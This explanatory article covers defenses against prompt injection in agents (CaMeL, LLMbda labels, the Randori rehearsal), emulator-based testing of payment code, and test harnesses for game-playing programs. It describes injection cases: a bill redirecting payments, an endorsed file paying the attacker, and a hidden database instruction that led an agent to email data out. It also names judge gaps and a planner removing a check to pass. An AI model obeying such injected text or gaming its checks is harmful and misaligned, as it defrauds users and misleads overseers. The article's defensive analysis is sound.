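In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a bill that says to send all the money to another account. One defense, used by an earlier system called CaMeL, divides the work between two models. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a program, the plan. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can then affect which of the plan's branches runs but can't add new ones.

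Plans often fail at first, and the usual fix is to show the model the error and ask for a new plan. But the error may depend on untrusted text. If a plan finds no amount in a bill sent by an attacker and quotes the bill in its error message, the model reads the attacker's text. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this risk. Garby and colleagues object that censoring gives no formal guarantee, and that CaMeL treats each new plan as untainted even though it depends on how the last one failed.

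### Labels on data and conversations

LLMbda (pronounced "L-L-Em-da") extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions. It adds commands for prompting a model and labels that record where data came from and who may read it. ToolPro's labels, by contrast, describe what a call does. The rehearsal depends on these rules:

- Text from a file is untrusted.
- Anything a program computes from untrusted data is untrusted too, and so is anything it computes in a branch that it chose because of such data.
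- Once a conversation with a model contains untrusted text, everything the model then writes in it is untrusted, including code.
- A tool can test the labels of its inputs and stop the program if they are wrong. The live `send_money` tool requires a trusted recipient.
- The command `endorse` turns an untrusted value into a trusted one, but has no such effect inside untrusted code.

If a plan fails while reading a real bill and the error goes back to the planner, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does the next plan. `send_money` would then reject every recipient in that plan, even one the user had named. In a rehearsal with an invented account, all the data is trusted, so the planner can read the errors and try again.

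Some tasks need untrusted data. In Garby and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50. The plan has to endorse those details before it can pay. The planner decides on this endorsement before the agent reads the website, so the website's text can't influence the decision.

### From practice plan to final plan

1. The planner gets the task, a description of the tools and a notice that this is practice. It writes a plan as a function of the account's state.
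2. The agent runs the plan on the mock state, which holds the invented account.
3. If the plan reports an error, the agent adds the error to the instructions and asks for another plan in a new conversation, up to a limit.
4. If the plan reports no error, the agent asks the planner for a final version, in the same conversation.
5. The final version runs once on the real state.

The tools behave differently in the two runs:

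| Tool | Rehearsal | Live run |
|---|---|---|
| `get_balance` | Reads the mock state | Reads the real state |
| `read_file` | Returns the same placeholder sentence for every file | Returns the file's text, labeled untrusted |
| `send_money` | Returns the state unchanged | Checks the labels and adds a payment |
| `update_password` | Returns the state unchanged | Checks that the new password is trusted and changes it |

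The rehearsal can reveal faulty code, such as a plan that reads a nonexistent field. It also lets the system settle the whole text of the plan, including every tool call and endorsement, before any real data arrives. But one rehearsal tests only the branches that the mock data triggers.

The agent also never rehearses the final plan. The planner's last instructions are to drop any names or descriptions it took from the mock data and have the quarantined model find the right records instead. This avoids searching the real account for an invented payment, but new code may then run for the first time on the real account. If the practice attempts run out, the agent requests a final plan anyway, without including the last error.

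Label errors don't show up in the rehearsal either. A plan that takes an account number from a file without endorsing it will pass, because the inactive `send_money` accepts anything, but the live tool will stop it. Garby and colleagues suggest simulating label checks in the rehearsal, so that the planner could correct such mistakes before the live run. *SPA* (2026), another defense against prompt injection, checks every flow of data in a complete plan before any tool runs.

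They also say that the rehearsal keeps the agent from getting stuck in a live run and repeating payments when it tries again. The agent does run the final plan only once, but a label error could still stop that plan after its first payment, and at a real bank that payment would not be undone.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, assumed that a model always gives the same answer to the same conversation. A July revision removed this assumption and added the rehearsal.

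The main theorem compares two runs that differ only in their untrusted data. If both runs always finish, every trusted result must have the same probability in both. If they may fail to finish, the theorem allows a small difference:

difference ≤ (p₁ + p₂) / 2

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second runs don't finish. The difference is half the sum of the gaps between the two runs' probabilities for each possible trusted result. If one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the difference is at most 0.03.

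For a payment, this means that changing the text of a bill can't change the recipient that `send_money` accepts, unless the plan endorses something from the bill. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't expose secrets. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, and proved that their interpreter follows the rules of the calculus.

The guarantee covers only what each tool checks. The published `send_money` requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted amount, so text in a bill could change the amount without endorsement. `schedule_transaction` checks the amount but not the recipient. Garby and colleagues say they deliberately used simpler rules than CaMeL's for this trial.

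The theorems also don't show that a plan will do what the user wants, or that it will behave in the live run as it did in the rehearsal.

### Two payments from one balance

The following example is invented. An account holds 100 dollars, and a plan sends 60 dollars to each of two people, checking the balance before each payment:

```
if get_balance(state) >= 60:
    state = send_money("Ana", 60, state)
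if get_balance(state) >= 60:
    state = send_money("Ben", 60, state)
```

The table compares the inactive tool with a real bank and with a mock that keeps its own balance.

| | Inactive `send_money` | Mock with its own balance | Real bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at the first check | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balance at the second check | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Payments the plan makes | Ana and Ben | Ana | Ana |

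With the inactive tool, both payments look possible. At the real bank, the plan's second check prevents an overdraft, so Ben gets nothing. A plan that checked only once, at the start, would pass the same rehearsal and then try to spend 120 dollars.

The rehearsal also skips any code that handles a low balance. If the plan has a branch that tells the user Ben's payment didn't go through, a mistake in that branch first appears after Ana has received her money.

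A mock that updates a private copy of the balance would reveal the problem, much as EffectMatch's private copies reveal what a tool call changes. This mock would be easy to write in LLMbda because a tool is a function that takes a state and returns a new one. The mock `send_money` would return a state with the balance reduced by 60 dollars, without moving any real money.

Such a mock still needs realistic numbers, because if the invented account held 500 dollars, both payments would go through in the rehearsal. The mock would also need the bank's other rules. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark in which agents' actions change the records of a simulated bank, a balance alone doesn't establish whether money is available for a particular use.

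Rehearsing on a fork of the live account would provide the correct account balance, but it would also bring in real files and messages from strangers. An error that depended on them would make the planner's conversation untrusted, which the rehearsal is meant to avoid. The fork could instead copy only trusted figures, such as the balance, and keep the placeholder for files.

### Results on simulated banking tasks

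Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the banking part of *AgentDojo* (2024), the hidden-instruction benchmark used in the LACUNA tests. They ran each of 16 tasks three times without attacks and three times with each of nine attacks. They also reran CaMeL with and without its security checks.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved without attacks | Tasks solved under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% |
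| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 60.2% |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% |

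Randori solved about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and roughly twice as many as CaMeL did with them. But with only 16 different tasks, the margins of error in the third column are between 19 and 27 percentage points. Many of the attacked CaMeL runs didn't finish, and one of CaMeL's figures covers only 135 of the planned 432 runs.

The comparison with CaMeL's checks switched on is also uneven because Randori's tools had looser rules. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori's solve rate was 27 points higher than CaMeL's, and still 17 points higher without endorsement, so endorsement explains only part of the gap. The remaining 17 points could come from the looser rules, the rehearsal or chance.

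Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both with GPT-5.2. In each, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The plan endorsed what it read and paid the attacker. Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack, but it also can't do the task when the file is genuine.

The benchmark can show only a little of what the label checks add. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that a plan for the task wouldn't normally contain. With MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL resisted 378 of 382 attacks even with its checks off.

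The results also don't show whether the rehearsal helps, because Garby and colleagues didn't test Randori without it or with a mock that updates its state. These tests couldn't have exposed the problem with the two payments either, because the simulated bank's live `send_money` adds a payment to the transaction list but doesn't lower the balance. The second check would read 100 there too.

### What carries over to the live run

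The limits on which tools a plan may call, and with which data, don't depend on whether `send_money` worked in the rehearsal. They hold even for a plan that failed every practice run, because real data can't add a tool call to the final plan and the live tools check the labels on the data they receive.

A fixed plan can still give an attacker a lot of choice. For a task that said to follow a file's instructions, CaMeL's planner wrote a plan with a branch for every tool. With the security checks off, the attacker's text could select any of them.

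The limits can also fail when one of the tools is itself an agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The first two agents kept to their plans, but an instruction hidden in the applicant database reached the third agent as part of its request, and that agent wrote a plan that included emailing the data to an outsider.

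Anything that depends on an earlier write may behave differently in the rehearsal and the live run. For example, suppose a plan pays 60 dollars at a time until the balance is below 60. In the live run, with a real bank, it stops after one payment. In the rehearsal, the inactive tool leaves the balance unchanged, so the plan keeps running until it reaches the interpreter's step limit.

An inactive tool can also make a good plan fail in rehearsal. Suppose a plan makes a payment, then reports an error if the payment isn't in the list of transactions. In the rehearsal the payment never appears, so the agent rejects the plan and asks for another. The planner could then pass the rehearsal by removing the check, and the final plan might leave it out too.

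## A payment emulator that shared its client's mistake

Randori's practice bank ignored payments, so a plan could pass the rehearsal and fail at a real bank. An emulator is a program that imitates an outside service closely enough to test other software against it. It is more realistic than the practice bank because it can keep track of payments and return errors, but whoever writes it has to know how the service behaves.

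In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) describes an emulator that got one error message wrong. The payment code Dubray tested on it got the same message wrong, so the tests passed.

### What Dubray set out to verify

Claude models wrote the code that runs the till in Dubray's restaurant. The till, the card terminal and the payment company Finix have to agree on whether a customer has paid. The till can't contact the terminal directly, so it sends Finix a request to start a payment, which Finix calls a transfer, and then checks with Finix every two seconds whether the transfer has gone through. Dubray wanted to know whether the till could lose a payment, charge a customer twice or confirm a cancellation after the card had been charged.

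If Finix's response gets lost, the till can't tell whether the transfer exists. The code deals with this as follows:

1. It repeats the request once with the same idempotency key, so that Finix can recognize the repeat.
2. If Finix reports a duplicate, the till looks up the existing transfer and uses its result.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, the till tries to cancel the payment on the terminal.
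4. If the outcome is still unknown, the till saves a recovery note, and a later check finds out what happened.

Dubray ran the unmodified code against the emulator, which can simulate declines, cancellations, duplicate requests and partial approvals. The 23 scenarios produced 101 traces, each containing the till's state before an action, the action, and the state afterward.

Claude models also wrote a formal description of the till and its surroundings. The description's rules for the till reproduced all 101 records. A model checker, a program that explores every state such a description can reach, then searched the description for lost payments and other errors.

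The main procedure passed, but the audit found seven gaps in how the till handled failures. In the most serious one, an employee cancels while the till's request is on its way to Finix. Finix creates the transfer after the cancellation, the customer can still tap a card, and the till never records the charge. Dubray reproduced this gap and two others on the emulator, so the emulator helped find real faults in the code.

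### One repeated payment

Dubray then sent a few requests to Finix's own test environment, using the same interface version as the till. The first request created a transfer, and the second repeated it with the same idempotency key. Finix answered the repeat with status 422, which means a request is valid in form but can't be carried out.

The emulator also returned 422 for a duplicate. The difference was in the body of the error, shown here in simplified form with an invented identifier. The emulator returned:

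```
{ "transfer": "TR123" }
```

Finix returned:

```
{ "message": "... TR123 ...",
  "_links": { "transfer": { "href": ".../transfers/TR123" } } }
```

The till's client, the part of the code that communicates with Finix, looked for the identifier only in the `transfer` field. When Dubray gave the client the real response, it raised a general error instead of the specific error for duplicates, so the rest of the till's code received no indication that the transfer already existed.

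| | With the emulator's response | With Finix's response |
|---|---|---|
| Error from the client | Duplicate payment | General error |
| The till's next step | Looks up the existing transfer | Tries to cancel on the terminal, then saves a recovery note |
| If the customer has already paid | Records the payment at once | Leaves the order waiting for the later check |

The last two rows follow from the code, and Dubray doesn't report that this happened to a real customer. The likely harm is a delay, because the recovery note lets the till find the payment later. The cancellation attempt could also interrupt an unrelated payment, since it applies to whatever the terminal is showing.

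An order can also look unpaid while it waits for the check. In a separate model of two payment attempts, Dubray found that one of the till's two payment routes let staff charge the customer again before the check had finished. A client that started a new payment with a new key after every general error would be even more dangerous.

The faulty client also happened to prevent a worse error. The model checker had found that if Finix reported a duplicate and the lookup then failed, the till would report the payment as declined without saving a recovery note. The customer could still pay, and the till would lose track of the charge. With the faulty client, Finix's actual response never leads the code to this step. Repairing only the client would have made the lost charge possible, but Dubray's repair also makes the till save a recovery note in that case.

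Dubray often refers to the "production API", but the experiment's requests went to Finix's test environment, which Finix's *API Reference* describes as entirely separate from the live one. The two may behave differently, as Checkout.com's test and live environments did in how long idempotency keys lasted. Dubray also had no activated card terminal there and used a payment without a physical card, whereas the restaurant's till takes payments through a terminal. Other versions of Finix's interface may arrange the error differently, so the finding applies only to the version that the till uses.

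### Why the tests and the proof missed it

In software testing, an oracle is whatever is used to determine whether a result is correct. Dubray calls the emulator a correlated oracle because it shared the errors of the code it was supposed to test. The emulator and the code came from the same repository, the same author and the same family of models.

More tests on the emulator would not have exposed the mistake, because every simulated duplicate had its identifier in the `transfer` field, where the client looked for it. For the same reason, a high score on the traces is not evidence that a program works with Finix. Dubray asked seven models to write specifications of the till, and Claude Fable 5 reproduced all 101 records in each of its 15 attempts. This shows that its specifications matched the till's behavior with the emulator.

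The formal description had a similar blind spot. It represented a duplicate as an event that the till recognizes, without the fields of the error message. The model checker could try this event in every possible order with the others, but it had no case in which the till failed to recognize a duplicate. The result it proved has this form:

correct code + correct assumptions about Finix → no lost payment

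A proof that rests on a false assumption is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the real system. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) makes the same point about software that agents write. Verification can check a program against its specification, but it can't ensure that the real environment matches the assumed one.

An earlier draft of Dubray's repair issued refunds automatically. The model checker found that the draft prevented double refunds only if Finix recognized repeated refund requests, and Dubray had not tested whether it did. The final repair leaves refunds to people, because Dubray didn't want every employee to be able to issue one through the till.

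Coding agents often write stand-ins for outside services along with the code that uses them. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied changes made in 2025 to 2,168 software projects. Among the changes that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks or similar stand-ins, compared with 26% of the others. The study didn't measure how many of these stand-ins were wrong.

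### Recorded responses

Dubray found this fault by passing one recorded duplicate error from Finix through the client. The same recording can now serve as a permanent test.

But somebody has to record the right case. Duplicate errors are rare in ordinary traffic, so a developer would probably have to cause one on purpose, as Dubray did. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a sample payment service that declines charges above $100. A tool that replayed recorded traffic approved a charge of $100.01 because the recordings contained no declined payment.

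In Zhang's 110 test scenarios, replay returned the values that the calling program needed in at most 1% of cases. This is a harsh measure of recordings, since the traces didn't include the contents of responses. But a more elaborate method that did have real responses, all from successful requests, returned the needed values in only 7% of cases.

Zhang's alternative is to have a language model answer each request during the test. The model gave the right values in 93% of scenarios when it could read the service's source code, but in only 18% when it couldn't. A restaurant doesn't have Finix's source code, so 18% is the relevant figure here. One example of a real response raised the share of scenarios with the right structure from 33% to 77%, so recordings can help in writing an emulator as well as a client.

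### Contract tests

A contract test checks whether a stand-in returns the same results as the real service. Trenk and Bly, in *Test Doubles*, a chapter of a book on software engineering at Google, recommend writing tests against the service's interface and running them on both. For the duplicate error, such a test could look like this (an untested sketch):

```
key = new_key()
first = create_transfer(1000, key)
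error = error_from(create_transfer(1000, key))
assert client.read_duplicate(error) == first.id
```

This test would have passed on Dubray's emulator and failed in Finix's test environment. The last line is essential because a test that checked only for status 422 would have passed in both places. Running the client's own code on the response also means the developer doesn't have to list every field the client uses.

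Developers can run their ordinary tests against the emulator and run the contract tests less often. The article *Contract Test* (2011) suggests that once a day is often enough, because these tests check for changes in the service, not in the developer's code. It recommends comparing the format of responses, since details such as dates and identifiers will differ. Someone should investigate a failed contract test, but the failure needn't block a release.

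Dubray corrected both the client and the emulator to match the response from the test environment. The emulator may still be wrong about other responses. For example, Finix's documentation doesn't say whether canceling a payment on the terminal also stops a request that is still on its way, and the most serious gap in the till depends on the answer. A contract test could check this, though reproducing the race may take many attempts and a real terminal.

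A contract test checks only the behavior somebody thought to test. For the rest, Trenk and Bly suggest that a stand-in should raise an error when a program uses a feature it doesn't support. If the emulator's author had been unsure about duplicates and followed this advice, the tests would have stopped with an error instead of passing because of a guess.

### An emulator by someone else

If a different person or model writes the emulator, its mistakes are less likely to match the client's. When the two disagree, a test fails, and somebody has to find out which is right. This separation helps less if both writers rely on the same misleading documentation.

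Finix's documentation could have misled either author. Its *Error Codes* describes a `transfer` field in error messages, but says Finix fills it in only when the failed request created a transfer. A repeated request creates none. The client's author may have overlooked this condition, although Dubray doesn't say where the mistake came from.

Finix's documentation is also inconsistent about repeated requests. According to its guide to idempotency keys, an identical repeat returns the original response, and a different request with the same key may cause an error. According to the *API Reference*, any repeat causes an error. Dubray doesn't say whether the two requests were otherwise identical. An independent author who followed the guide might have written an emulator that returns the original transfer without an error. That could also be wrong, but the mismatch with the client would have drawn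 attention to the question.

Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee better tests. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small programs and compared how many each set of tests caught. Tests by the model that had written the software caught 85.1% on average. Tests by a fresh copy of the same model, without access to the earlier conversation, caught 95.4%. Tests by a model from another company caught 85.1%, although that model may have been weaker at the task. The original software was correct in every run, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fresh copy would avoid a misreading like the one about Finix.

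The provider is best placed to write an emulator, and Trenk and Bly recommend that the team behind the real service maintain it. If the provider doesn't offer one, developers can use its other software as a reference. The security company StrongDM had coding agents build imitations of Slack, Okta and other services from their public documentation. Willison (2026) writes in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents also had to make each imitation work with the service's widely used client libraries. Those libraries come from outside the project, so they are less likely to share its mistakes. However, a library that never reads a duplicate error can't show where the identifier belongs.

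StrongDM also compares its imitations with the live services. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* says the team keeps comparing them until it stops finding differences, but doesn't say how many differences the team found or which error cases it tried.

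## Game players written by models and the interface they are tested on

Dubray's emulator could be wrong about Finix because its author had to guess how Finix behaves. Games are easier to test against, because a developer can often run the whole game. The program that plays it also has a simple job. It receives an observation, such as the positions of the pieces, and returns a move, which the game carries out if the rules allow it:

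play(observation) → move

A program can still do well in tests and badly afterward if the test reveals hidden cards, uses slightly different physics or waits for slow answers.

### What the player's code can see

*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned 568 web games into test environments. A coding agent called the Builder adapts each game and defines tasks, such as delivering enough iron to buy a drill. Another agent, the Coding Player, writes a Python program that plays the game without calling a model. With GPT-6.1 Sol, writing the program cost $10.80 per game, and running it cost $0.13 per hour of play. Having the same model play directly from screenshots cost about $55 an hour.

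The scoring code reads the game's internal variables to measure progress, but the player's program doesn't receive them. For each game, the Coding Player writes a probe that collects chosen fields from the running game and passes them to `act(policy_state)`, the function that chooses the next input.

In Minesweeper, for example, the probe may pass on the numbers on opened squares but not the positions of mines under unopened ones. It must also withhold face-down cards, the next random number and the schedule of future enemies. It may report exact distances and speeds, even though a person couldn't judge them as precisely by eye.

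A program that could read the mines would win every test and then fail wherever it received only the visible board. To avoid this, the Coding Player has to build and check the probe as follows:

1. It takes every field from a named source, such as a game object or an element of the web page.
2. If something is visible on the screen but the probe can't read it without changing the game, the Coding Player asks the Builder to add it.
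3. It compares each added field with the screen before the program relies on it.
4. It reports a task as passed only after two successful runs with the final versions of the probe and the program.

The ban on hidden information is an instruction to the model that writes the probe, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how often probes broke it. Shopify's input queries have a similar weakness, because whoever writes the function also chooses its data.

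A probe can also show too little. In the game *Strike Force Heroes*, at first the program couldn't read the positions of the player, the soldiers or the flags, and it solved none of the five tasks. After the Builder added these fields, the program solved four.

To measure the effect of such requests and of bug reports, Jiang and colleagues built 20 games with 145 tasks. The Builder received the players' reports and made repairs in one setting but not in the other. A task counted as correct if it ran the original game and measured progress and success faithfully. It counted as solved if it was correct and the program completed it from two different random starts.

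| Model used as Builder | Result | Without reports | With reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Correct tasks | 94 | 105 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Solved tasks | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Correct tasks | 136 | 136 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Solved tasks | 62 | 82 |

With the stronger Builder, reports did not increase the number of correct tasks, but the programs solved 20 more. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to richer observations and clearer instructions for the controls.

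The weaker Builder also made mistakes that its own tests missed, because it designed the test inputs and chose the variables itself. In *There Is No Game*, it connected its progress measure to the game's events before some of the variables existed, so progress stopped at 90%. All nine tasks were wrong until the Coding Player reported the problem and it was repaired, after which they were all correct and solved.

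These nine tasks account for most of the 12 extra solutions with GPT-6.1 Terra. Results for single games varied a lot. In *Dome Romantik*, correct tasks rose from five to six after a repair, but solved tasks fell from four to zero.

### How much two runs of the same program differ

Jiang and colleagues also ran finished programs repeatedly and compared the runs in two ways. The first is the average gap in progress over time:

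progress distance = (1/T) × ∫ |progress in run a − progress in run b| dt

T is the length of the longest run. Suppose two 20-second runs each jump from no progress to halfway, one after 10 seconds and the other after 12, and stay there. They differ by 50 percentage points for two of the 20 seconds, so their distance is 5%. Across 1,348 tasks, the average distance was 7.3%.

The second measure is the number of key presses that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run into the other, divided by the number of presses in the longer run. The average was 0.28. A model that chose every move from screenshots had distances of 10.2% on the first measure and 0.48 on the second, though on a different set of tasks.

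Each new run of a program used a different random seed, which changed the game's chance events. A program that reacts to where enemies appear should press different keys when they appear elsewhere. The figures therefore don't show how much runs with the same seed would differ, for instance because of small delays in the browser.

### Two copies of the same rules

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) removes this variation by fixing the seed and the length of each time step. In each of its 72 tasks, a coding agent writes part of a game made with the Godot engine. Some tasks fit the pattern of a function that proposes moves. In one, the agent writes `decide(state)`, which receives an enemy's position, its goal and the time, and returns the direction the enemy should move in the next frame. The enemy must reach its goal without touching a wall.

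The agent gets a playable project with a preview that runs one example arena. The judge, an automated program that decides whether the submission passes, tests the code in other arenas. Both use a copy of the same simulation core, which contains the game's constants, builds the state for `decide` and controls events during the run. Judging goes as follows:

1. The judge copies the agent's whole project into a separate container with no network access.
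2. It lays its own frozen files over the copy, including the simulation core, the arenas and the checks. Only the files the agent was supposed to write remain from the submission.
3. It runs the game in several scenarios and checks the rules at every tick, the smallest time step of the simulation.

The preview accurately represents judging because the same code prepares the function's input and runs the game in both. The input fields and their meanings stay the same even though the arenas differ. The judge can use only information that is also available in the preview, and may not add requirements the agent couldn't have known about.

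An agent may widen a doorway in its own project to see whether its code gets stuck there, or even delete the check for touching a wall. The second step adds the judge's files after the agent's project, so they replace these changes. In the reverse order, the code would be judged with the wider doorway.

The protection has a gap because the submitted code runs inside the game's own process. The enemy's function also receives an object for querying the game world, so it isn't confined the way a Shopify Function is. It could attach a timer to the enemy and use it to act when the game hasn't called the function. The judge checks for unexpected parts, such as this timer, while the game runs. But Che and colleagues don't try to stop code that rewrites the judge in memory.

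### If the copies drift apart

The following example is invented but uses constants from one of the tasks, in which a guard jumps between platforms. The guard runs at 200 units per second and jumps upward at 400, and gravity is 980. A jump to a platform of the same height therefore covers about 163 units:

200 × (2 × 400 / 980) ≈ 163

Suppose somebody raises gravity to 1,100 in the judge's copy and forgets to change the preview. The same jump then covers only about 145 units in the judge's copy. Code that jumps 155 units succeeds every time in the preview, but the guard falls into the pit when the judge runs it.

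Laying the judge's files on top ensures that every submission is tested under the same rules, but it doesn't help here because the agent developed its code under different ones. The agent would fail for following the preview, and the failure would look like an ordinary mistake in its code.

Settings can cause drift too. One Godot setting lets the engine rebuild its navigation map, which characters use to find paths, in the background. When Che and colleagues repeated the same command with this setting on, the new map was ready after two, three or four frames. With the setting off, it always took one, so they require it to be off in both copies. They also require three runs of the same solution to match bit for bit, and each test result on the developer's machine to match the one in the judge's container.

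Matching copies can still share a mistake, and the judge can lack a necessary check. To find missing checks, Che and colleagues wrote 666 faulty solutions for 36 tasks, each with one required ability removed. The original checks accepted 127 of them, which revealed 24 missing checks in 19 tasks. With those checks added, three results from real coding agents changed from pass to fail.

### What a faithful preview leaves out

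Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 52.78% of the tasks, the most of any of the 20 combinations of model and agent software. It solved 61.90% of the tasks with a single game mechanic, 53.57% of those with several, and 43.48% of those inside larger projects. Newer models may do better. Across all combinations, the submitted code ran but broke a rule of the game in 74.3% of failed scenarios.

Most of these failures would not have shown up in the preview. When Che and colleagues rejudged 488 failed submissions using only the preview's scenario, 418 passed. In one task, the character climbs a step from one side in the preview, but in a scored scenario it approaches from the other side and there is a wall farther along. Code that recognizes steps only from the first side passes the preview but fails the scored scenario, although both scenarios follow the same rules.

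Checking only the final state of each run, in all scenarios, would have let 64 of the 488 pass. Such a check misses, for example, an enemy that clips a wall and still reaches its goal.

Some scenarios also change the length of a time step. Suppose a character must wait one second between attacks, and its code counts 60 frames. This is correct at 60 frames per second, but at 30 the character waits two seconds. The code should instead add up the step lengths it receives.

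However, the simulation waits for the submitted function before it moves on. If the function takes half a second to choose a direction, the enemy and everything else stand still for that half second.

### Correct moves that arrive too late

In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a program to play a browser game that runs in real time. The model can test the program on saved screenshots with no time limit before submitting it. The program then plays the live game for up to 60 seconds, and the model can't change it during the run.

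The program's inputs are the latest screenshot and whatever notes it kept from earlier calls. It returns one action and its updated notes. The software that connects it to the game works on a clock with a tick every 200 milliseconds:

- At each tick, it takes the latest screenshot and sends the next waiting action to the game.
- It has at most one call to the program in progress. If a call takes longer than a tick, no second call starts alongside it.
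- When a call finishes, its action waits for a later tick. The next call gets the newest screenshot, and the program never sees the ones it missed.

Qiu and colleagues give the example of a collision that is one second away and takes 300 milliseconds to avoid, so the right action has to begin within 700 milliseconds. The table applies their timing to three invented programs that all choose the same correct action. Each call starts at time zero, with the obstacle already visible.

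| Time to choose the action | Action reaches the game at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 200 ms | Avoids the collision |
| 350 ms | 400 ms | Avoids the collision |
| 650 ms | 800 ms | Collides |

The slowest program has its answer before the deadline but misses the deadline while waiting for the next tick. The middle program can also fail if the obstacle appears just after a call has started, because it has to finish that call before it can see the obstacle. Its response then reaches the game at about 800 milliseconds. All three programs would pass every test on saved screenshots.

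Even a fast program acts on a slightly outdated screenshot. Qiu and colleagues examined a 153-line program that plays 2048, a tile-merging puzzle. In one recorded step, it chose a move in 5 milliseconds, but the key press went out 201 milliseconds after the tick on which the program received the screenshot. The program allows for outdated screenshots by predicting how its last move changed the board and comparing that prediction with the screenshot it receives.

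### A simulator with a fixed delay

A test can include a delay of the wrong length. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small model to play directly, without writing a program. For Stack, a game in which the player drops blocks to build a 30-layer tower, they trained it further in a simulator. The simulator paused while the model thought, then always advanced the game by three seconds.

In the real game, the model's median response time was 4.15 seconds, and it had no action ready on 42% of ticks. The tower reached an average of 3.25 layers, compared with 4.00 in the simulator. The delay may not explain the gap, because the simulator also had different graphics and the averages come from only four and eight games.

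In a test that changed only the delay, a hand-written program completed the tower in 14 of 16 simulated games with a fixed three-second delay, and in 13 of 16 with varying delays based on measured response times. A difference of one game could easily be chance.

### Before and after live feedback

After each live run, the model that writes the program receives screenshots, records of inputs and their timing, and error messages, but not the judge's score. It can then revise the program, submitting up to eight versions in total. Over 170 tasks, the best submission averaged 47.80% of the goal, compared with 30.90% for the small model that played directly.

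This comparison favors the programs. Each program's result is the best of up to eight runs, while the small model had one three-minute run. A larger model also wrote the programs. When that model played 31 of the tasks directly, it reached 26.46%, and its programs reached 32.30%. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −1.6 to 13.2 percentage points, so the programs' true advantage could be zero.

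Qiu and colleagues don't report an average for first submissions, so the overall effect of revision is unknown. They do give the scores for several individual cases:

| Game and goal | Scores of successive submissions |
|---|---|
| 2048, 1,024 points | 3,192 on the first submission |
| Edge Surf, 800 points | 751, 893 |
| Snake, 6 apples, developer A | 1, 2, 10, 6 |
| Snake, 6 apples, developer D | 0, 0, 2, 1, 6, 6, 4, 6 |
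| NS-Shaft, 15 seconds of survival | 6.8, 12.0, 2.5, 18.3, 14.0 (submissions 4 to 8) |

Edge Surf is the clearest example of a revision that reached the goal after a live run. Developer D's jump from one apple to six came after it read developer A's code, so live feedback wasn't the only cause. Some revisions made programs worse. In NS-Shaft, survival time fell from 12 seconds to 2.5 before the next version reached the goal.

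Some of the improvement may come from more attempts. When Qiu and colleagues took the best of four separate development runs for each task, the average rose from 47.80% to 65.21%, even though the four developers shared only their starting material. Four developers who reviewed each other's work halfway through reached 59.82% with the same total limits.

The researchers also didn't rerun the best programs to see whether they would succeed again. In Snake, developer A's program collected ten apples on its third submission, and nobody knows how many it would have collected in another game.
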